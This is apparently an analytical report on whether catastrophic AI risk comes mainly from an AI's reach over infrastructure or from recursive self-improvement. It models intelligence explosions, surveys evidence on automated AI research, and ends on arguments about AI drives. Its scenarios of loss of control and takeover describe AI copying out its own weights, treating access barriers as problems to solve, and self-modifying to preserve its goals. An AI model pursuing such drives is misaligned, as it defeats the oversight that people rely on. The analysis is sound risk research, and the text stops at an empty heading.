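# Does catastrophic risk from capable AI come from its reach over infrastructure or from self-improvement?

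## What reach and self-improvement mean, and what the dispute is about

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often point to two ways a capable AI system could do damage on the scale of a whole society or the human species. One is through its reach, meaning the networks, payment systems, power grids, data centres and machines it can affect. The other is through self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, possibly faster than anyone outside the process can respond. If reach matters most, the decisions to watch are those of the banks, utilities and governments that connect AI to things people depend on, but if self-improvement matters most, they are those of a few AI laboratories.

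Two imaginary systems show how the accounts differ. One is extremely able and solves research problems that human specialists cannot, but it runs on a single isolated computer, without an internet connection or tools, and its operators read its answers on a screen. The other is mediocre. It misreads documents and loses track of long tasks, yet a bank has authorised it to release payments on a network that thousands of firms use. The bank's system could do expensive damage immediately, by mistake and without any plan, while the isolated system could do none directly. But there is reason to think the isolated system is more likely to eventually escape all human control, since it might persuade its operators to connect it, or design a successor that they do connect.

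Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even an isolated system with only a text interface has indirect influence when people rely on what they read. Their risk model therefore does not multiply capability by access, because zero access would make the whole score zero even though the system could still affect the world through a person who acts on its output.

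### Reach

Reach is what an AI system can affect, whether someone granted it that power or it took it. The most useful breakdown is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to prepare. The report lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk.

- Criticality is how much depends on the systems that the AI interacts with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms rank high. A photo library ranks low.
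- Access is the set of channels and resources through which the AI can act, such as an internet connection, cloud servers, conversations with users, or the interfaces through which one program calls another. Some authors call these "affordances".
- Permissions are the actions that the AI has authority to take through its access, such as running code, sending payments or opening accounts.

An AI system can have access to infrastructure without having every permission over it. For example, a system that can read a hospital's records but not change them lacks the permission that would make its access most dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki use read-only database access as an example of a restriction that removes one kind of harm but leaves others, because the system's output may still pass to a person or program with wider powers. They also warn that a system's technical access may exceed its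 authorisation. Bengio and colleagues allow for this too, since their condition is that systems operate where they "have or can gain the access" to cause harm.

Reach depends more on how a model is deployed than on the model itself. Bengio and colleagues compare a system that has access to cloud infrastructure with a customer service chatbot. The cloud system, unlike the chatbot, has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The same model could run both, so an operator can raise or lower reach within hours without any advance in AI.

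### Self-improvement

Self-improvement, in the broad sense, covers every way AI systems help produce more capable AI systems. One narrow form is self-modification, in which a system alters itself or builds its successor on its own initiative. Another is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems, usually because a company has told them to. Self-modification raises the question of what the system would choose to do. That question hardly arises in automated research because the company decides to pursue it, but it is still uncertain how good the work is and how much it speeds up AI development.

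An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. Estimates of its speed depend heavily on compute and on the returns to research effort, called r. Compute is the hardware and time available to train and run AI systems and to test ideas. The value of r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, fully automated research accelerates.

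The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea. According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good described the mechanism as early as 1959. He named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later authors usually date to 1965. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reproduces the key passage, in which Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He also thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, twice the money would fairly probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

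The definition implies almost directly that the machine could out-design its makers, but it does not imply an explosion. Each further gain might be smaller, take longer or require more resources than the one before, and the passage gives no rate of improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki list compute, energy, data, hardware, the throughput of experiments, human decisions and diminishing returns as possible limits on the self-improvement loop.

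The passage also does not describe a program that rewrites itself, though people often retell it that way. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise Good as proposing that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter". In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) has people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it is made, and then "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". That is much closer to automated research on request than to self-modification.

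The difference matters because people often answer a claim about one with evidence about the other. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, takes Good to mean a machine that redesigns itself. It objects that human teams conceived and built the main recent advances, including long-context models and methods that let a model compute for longer before it answers. This is reasonable evidence that nothing like self-modification produced those advances. It is weaker evidence about automated research, where a human team may have the idea while AI systems do a growing share of the labour.

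The same difficulty arises in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which asks the reader to imagine a deceptive AI that can also improve itself. Its supporting example is AlphaEvolve, a system that Google used to improve the training of the language models on which AlphaEvolve is based. Grey and Segerie grant that humans decide which of its algorithms to deploy. AlphaEvolve is therefore decent evidence that AI can contribute to AI research, but very little evidence that a system would start modifying itself unasked. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three claims: that AI can assist research, that better AI strengthens this assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

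### The outcomes at stake

People who argue about what drives the risk may also have different disasters in mind. The mildest kind this report covers is a very large disaster from which humanity recovers. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and they give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as examples.

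Sienicki and Sienicki define three permanent outcomes. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous. In extinction, no humans remain alive. These outcomes can overlap, and disempowerment can begin without a sudden disaster.

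Loss of control and takeover can both lead to such outcomes. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Takeover is the stronger term and means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. A program that copies itself from server to server and resists every attempt to remove it would be out of control even if it had gained little power over people.

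Sienicki and Sienicki offer a piece of bookkeeping that helps to keep the grades apart. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the probability that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers quiet routes such as gradual disempowerment. The formula comes with no estimates, but for illustration, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards would contribute half a percentage point to P(E). Evidence that a faulty AI system can halt payments or cut off power is relevant to P(C) only if the failure could spread far enough. It barely changes the estimate of Q, because societies have restored payments and power before. The argument that self-improvement is the main danger is largely about Q. An adversary far more able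 than any human institution might leave no opportunity to recover, or might bring about disempowerment without a catastrophe first.

### The two theses as their holders put them

Good was optimistic at first, and opened his paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He mentioned the danger only in a proviso, which, as Barrat notes, people tend to drop when they quote the passage. The machine would be the last invention humanity need make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Turing had been blunter in 1951, in a remark that Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, when he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Good later became pessimistic too. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "extinction" should replace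 "survival" in his opening sentence, because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Grey and Segerie state the modern thesis without Good's hope. In their view, recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps to make the next, creates a point of no return at which "safety measures become obsolete faster than humans can develop new ones". They attribute the lethality to "speed differentials that make human response impossible", because people need days or weeks to understand a threat and coordinate, while the system could act in hours. In that time it could attack infrastructure worldwide, release several bioweapons and seize critical resources. Self-improvement supplies the ability in this account, but each of these harms still depends on reach, the system's connections to the world. The thesis therefore also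 assumes that a sufficiently able system can obtain whatever reach it lacks, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

On the side of reach, Bengio and colleagues write that even if AI systems develop worrying capabilities and propensities, the likelihood and severity of loss of control "depend heavily on where and how those systems are deployed". But they treat the deployment environment as one of three conditions, alongside sufficient capability and a propensity to use it harmfully, and do not rank it above the others. They also count AI research and development, along with critical infrastructure, among the sensitive environments where people may deploy AI. An AI system working in an AI laboratory has reach over the development of its successors, so reach and self-improvement overlap where self-improvement would happen.

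Sienicki and Sienicki go somewhat further. They argue that a system can become highly consequential without outperforming people in every field, since a limited system with broad access and poor oversight can have substantial influence. They add that this does not show that a moderately capable system could bring about a permanent outcome, and that anyone who thinks it could still has to explain how.

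### Three meanings of "drives the risk"

The claim that reach or self-improvement "drives" the risk may mean that the factor is necessary, so that the catastrophe cannot happen without it. Some reach is almost trivially necessary, because a system that cannot affect anything cannot harm anyone. Self-improvement is much harder to defend as necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki call it a possible "risk amplifier" and hold that catastrophe could occur without it, and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that systems of roughly human ability could overpower humanity through numbers. But knowing that reach is necessary does little to separate dangerous deployments from harmless ones, because nearly every AI system in use has some reach.

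The claim may instead be about which factor accounts for most of the danger. The natural test is to remove one factor, hold the rest fixed and see how far the probability falls, but this works badly when the factors strengthen each other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a permanent outcome is 1% with wide reach alone, 1% with rapid self-improvement alone, and 10% with both. Removing either factor lowers the chance from 10% to 1%, so each "accounts for" 90% of the danger and the shares add up to 180%. Two people who each credit a different factor with most of the risk would both be right. A sensible answer has to specify the starting point, including how much reach AI systems already have and how much of AI research is already automated.

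Finally, people may mean that one factor is the better place to intervene. That depends on what a limit would sacrifice, who has the power to impose it and whether it would hold, none of which can be inferred from how much of the danger the factor accounts for. Bengio and colleagues list rules on access and permissions among the decisions that governments face now. They also note that keeping AI out of critical environments may forfeit some of its benefits, and that competition gives companies reasons to skimp on such limits. Someone who believes that self-improvement accounts for most of the danger could consistently work on permissions, because a grid operator can restrict its own systems without anyone else's agreement. Restraining AI research could still be the preferred approach for someone who believes that reach does most of the harm, on the grounds that there are far fewer frontier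 laboratories to supervise than deployments.

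## How AI systems could speed up AI research

To build a better AI system, a company needs people to think of improvements, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. AI systems already do part of this work. If they come to do most of it, each improved system adds to the labour available for improving the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible, though far from certain. Several of its 22 authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and most of the others are academics or policy researchers.

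### The feedback loop

In this loop, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better systems. Other technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers use computers to design computer chips. AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over. Chan and colleagues focus on software (algorithms, training data, code and research methods) because a company can start using an improved system almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

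AI systems could provide an enormous research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction.

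This estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research and none for customers. But even 1% of the estimated 20 million would be 200,000 researchers, so the workforce would still grow greatly if the estimate were far too high.

A much larger workforce would speed up AI research at least somewhat. Progress might not keep accelerating after that, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than the workforce.

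### What r determines

The returns to research effort, r, capture this balance. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, so that halving the compute each automated researcher needs lets the company run twice as many. By definition, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency r times. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now supplying that effort. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

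2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

| r | Effort for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 19% longer |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 28% shorter |

If r is below 1, progress continues but gradually slows, even with no humans involved. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and it accelerates faster the higher r is. If the first doubling of efficiency took 4.5 months, research would be running ten times as fast after about 14 months at r = 1.9, and after about three years at r = 1.2. Reaching that speed would take seven doublings at r = 1.9 and 20 at r = 1.2. Twenty doublings is a millionfold gain in efficiency, and software might reach its limits long before that.

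### How good the estimates are

The figures from 1.2 to 1.9 are central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report the 90% credible intervals as roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with a feedback loop that dies out. In the subtitle of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill describe the debate's data and assumptions as "shakier than most people realize".

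Chan and colleagues use the estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. They write the growth of software quality A as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is effective research labour, λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from the present pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Software progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

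A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6. Economic models of research usually cap λ at 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed at its average of 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.5, it would take nearly four years. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but the estimate of "about 1.5 years" also depends on this high λ.

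There are reasons to expect λ to be low for AI systems. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that adding agents and compute to a problem brings more loss and repetition. It predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, even with models at the core of development. Millions of copies of one model might well have more ideas in common than millions of people would.

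The tenfold figure also refers to software alone. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates the same loop, attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute. If that is right, and compute stayed constant as these models assume, software progress at ten times its present speed would make overall progress about five times as fast as today, which would still fit a year of progress into about ten weeks.

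Chan and colleagues list other possible errors in r. Compute grew quickly over the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a subfield, which could bias the result either way.

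A more basic difficulty is that the historical estimates measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends most directly on how efficiently it can run a trained model. When better training produces a smarter system, the equation has to convert the extra ability into extra researchers, and nobody knows how many researchers a given gain in ability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the relationship is proportional and call this "potentially questionable". The assumption could easily understate the effect, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

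### Compute

Researchers need to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If the supply of compute is fixed, a laboratory could have millions of automated researchers waiting for the same machines. How much this would slow them down depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Effective research effort F depends on research compute K and cognitive labour L:

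F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output.

With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 2KL/(K + L), so one unit of each input yields one unit of effort. If compute stays the same, ten times the labour yields 1.82 units and a hundred times yields 1.98. Even an unlimited supply of automated researchers would only double the research effort.

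The same arithmetic weakens an argument that Chan and colleagues use to suggest that more researchers would bring large speed-ups. They point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today. In this example, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research effort by 82%, but a tenfold increase less than doubles it. Losing most researchers can therefore slow progress severely even when adding many more would help little.

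The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a milder bottleneck, equivalent to σ of about 0.83. In that case, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster, fitting a year of progress into about 12 days. This bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after an intelligence explosion. The argument that compute is a safeguard therefore depends on σ being well below 1.

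Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. If a company buys much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, it can presumably substitute compute for researchers. They ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite answers.

The baseline version uses raw compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The alternative version uses the number of experiments that a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

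The results conflict because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier experiments became more expensive. Laboratories shifted their spending towards compute throughout. They bought more raw compute as it got cheaper, which looks like substitution for labour. But if compute is measured by the frontier experiments it can run, they spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, as companies do when they have no good alternative.

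Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant. But assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data could hardly show companies trading experiments for researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their frontier estimate badly wrong. They also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

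One reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points to past algorithmic improvements that made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If experiments of a fixed size are good enough, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers, and compute no longer sets a ceiling. But the reply fails if experiments have to be close to the scale of the latest model. Better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute in the final training run as well as in experiments, so a laboratory with fixed hardware can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before.

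Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. But some of the most valuable advances bring little benefit at small scale. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind current language models, which yields much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little.

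The same fact could limit progress even if experiments required no compute. If the best algorithms help only in very large training runs, a company with fixed hardware may discover them and be unable to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which algorithmic improvements raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. However, they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because companies kept scaling up. If compute were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that work well with the amount they had.

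### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

According to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Human demonstrations may not help much either once a system is better than the people giving them. Companies have responded by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Much of AI research suits this approach, because an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Biology is less suitable because feedback is slow, noisy and expensive.

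AI systems might become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming superhuman at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which contribute to algorithmic research, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. Self-improvement needs only the narrow ones. If the broad ones depend on data that automated researchers cannot easily produce, progress in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while most other abilities improved much more slowly. This would give society more time to prepare in areas such as biology, but probably not in computer security, where AI systems can also practise on tasks with quick, clear feedback.

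The parts of research that AI cannot do could also slow progress. If training a model consisted of two processes that each used half the compute, and AI could improve only one of them, it could at most halve the total compute. Individual improvements can also be limited. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates on the parts that AI can improve and then stalls until AI begins to help with the rest.

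Chan and colleagues are more optimistic that automation can overcome these obstacles. They cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation could, in principle, produce explosive growth even if humans still do some tasks. But that result assumes that hardware research is automated rapidly, as well as software research. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

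Finally, some processes just take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and a larger workforce does not automatically shorten it. Companies can partly get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training, or by making training more efficient so that a model needs less of it to reach a given level of ability. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

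### The shape of the growth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that what an explosion would look like depends heavily on the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go round the loop. Chan and colleagues' equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain feeding back instantly. Whenever r exceeds 1, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. With their average figures, this happens after about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and Chan and colleagues agree that the mathematics breaks down at the extreme, but Ord argues that the equation can mislead well before then.

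Real improvements come in steps, because someone has to design a change, carry it out and put the new system to work before it can help with the next change. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite no matter how large the gains become. It could become infinite by a given date only if the time per round shrank towards zero. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model, automated researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and complete infinitely many doublings within four years. The time needed for actual training runs and chip factories probably could not keep shrinking in this way for long.

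Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. An observer using the standard equation would conclude that an infinite spike was approaching, but this pattern continues indefinitely without one.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might plausibly go through several phases. Progress would start as exponential growth at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then later level off at some ceiling. That ceiling could come from the hardware, the training data or the general approach to AI, and might be well below the limits of intelligence.

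This makes the most extreme scenarios less likely, but it is only mildly reassuring, because a limit a thousand times above today's efficiency would still allow for disaster. A minimum time per generation is more useful because it gives people a chance to respond. If each new generation took at least three months, a laboratory would produce no more than four a year, and in principle people could examine each one before it began work on the next. The jump between generations could still be very large, and Ord notes that large jumps deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms that intermediate systems cause.

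He also points out that the usual models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not strictly in intelligence, because A normally measures efficiency. He considers this a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making systems more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their time.

### What AI systems contribute today

The sceptics' strongest point is the historical record. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) counts "exactly zero instances" of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea. It reports that experiments designed to produce such self-improvement made modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that AI performance has followed smooth trends as compute has grown, with no sign of a sudden acceleration.

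The paper also argues that research is yielding less for more money. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is poor evidence, because a test with a maximum score of 100% must show shrinking gains as systems approach it. Rising costs are also compatible with an explosion, because r can be above 1 even as ideas get harder to find, so long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Nearly all the researchers were human for most of this period, so the workforce could not have grown in the way the theory describes, and the smooth trends are weak evidence of what will happen after automation.

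Figures from 2026 show AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of the work. The figures below come from the companies themselves, as reported by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
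| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed under only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, in Anthropic's data | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not the same as more progress |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Covers decisions, not whole projects |
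| Share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running AI for internal coding | Hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 | Measures what OpenAI spends, not what it gains |

The 26% figure is the share of work that Anthropic says Claude "leads", meaning that AI completes the tasks while humans supervise from a distance. It does not mean that AI supplies 26% of the ideas or makes research 26% faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet".

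AI systems do well on some tests of research ability and fail others. An automated pipeline generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than in the main programme. Models also generally beat human experts who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

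Chan, Winter and colleagues extrapolate a benchmark trend to suggest that AI systems could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The benchmark comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they take a skilled person. This length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. The extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence, since METR's tasks extend only to about 16 hours. Ord adds that even an infinite score would show only that a system is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently, both of which are necessary for research.

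Estimates of how much faster AI makes people work vary widely. An experiment with software developers in early 2025 found that AI slowed them down. In a 2026 survey by METR, technical workers reported productivity gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and staff at Anthropic reported about 4 times. These are self-assessments, and Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high.

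Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless use it to test whether the loop is already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This is a necessary condition for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Their test multiplies three quantities:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort
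- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

The product of the three quantities has to exceed 1. The first, how much efficiency grows with research inputs, is set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index's historical relationship with compute implies that the third is 6.5. The remaining quantity is the increase in research effort from each additional index point, which must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

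Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. If engineers have since become four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. If they have become only twice as productive, it has risen by about 4% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

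This is probably the best reason to think that an explosion has not begun, but the margin is less secure than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that number and the same research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a genuine fourfold gain would exceed it. However, OpenAI's use of AI in research is growing rapidly, so research inputs may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

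Cunningham and colleagues also expect each new point to have a larger effect. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past 16 points may understate the value of the next one. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the authors call their calibration "very loose". They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

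AI companies hold most of the data that could narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much of a laboratory's research budget goes to running AI systems that do research, rather than to staff or experiments. In their model, a better AI researcher speeds up overall research in proportion to that share. If the share is still small, even a large improvement in AI systems would have a limited effect on the pace of AI progress.

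## Whether an AI system would choose to modify itself

Self-modification, unlike automated research, depends on what the AI system itself would choose, and researchers disagree about whether a capable system would choose it.

### The case that it would

The classic argument that an AI system would choose to modify itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and one possible action is to alter its own software or hardware. Omohundro (2008) points out that such changes last, so a useful one helps the system for the rest of its existence. For example, a chess program that found a faster way to search for moves would play better in every later game. He concludes that almost all AIs would have a drive to improve themselves.

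*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, adds that trying to prevent self-improvement would probably fail, and calls it "a hopeless task". If designers denied a capable system access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to altering itself, it might build a separate program to do what it could not.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Greater ability is an obvious candidate for such an aim. If the thesis is right, we could predict that a system would try to improve itself even if we didn't know its final goal.

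But the same reasoning gives a system grounds for caution, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still has that goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software can easily switch bodies or make exact copies of itself. Omohundro expects systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, because a subtle change to a system's goal could permanently set it against its present aims. His argument that systems would improve themselves therefore depends on their judging some changes safe enough.

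### Why a copied goal may not be enough

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) doubts that many AI systems would choose to improve themselves. He accepts the standard case for AI risk, which is that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown, and that aligning it (making its goals match its maker's) is hard. He argues that an AI that builds a stronger successor therefore faces the same threat as humans who build a stronger AI. Salib writes of AIs "fearing" their successors, but his argument requires only that they act as if they did.

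He first argues that this threat remains even if the successor receives a copy of its maker's goal. Suppose engineers reward an AI for each paperclip it makes, and the AI builds a stronger successor with the same reward rule. The successor gets credit only for its own paperclips, so the two systems compete for metal, and the successor will probably win.

The AI could avoid this by having both systems work towards a single shared score, or by retraining itself on the original score. Salib replies that a trained system may not care about the score, and may instead have learned to value something that usually accompanied reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, an AI that was rewarded for bending wire into paperclips might value bending metal. A more capable successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor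 would score higher, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The first AI could not simply copy its preference for bending into the successor, because that preference would be spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it could not use. This is good evidence that systems can learn the wrong goal from a reward, but weaker evidence about how often an already capable system would lose its goals through further training.

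Salib, commenting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, argues that a system could face the same problem if it changed itself instead of building a successor, because the altered system might have different goals and would then want to protect those rather than change back.

### The order in which abilities appear

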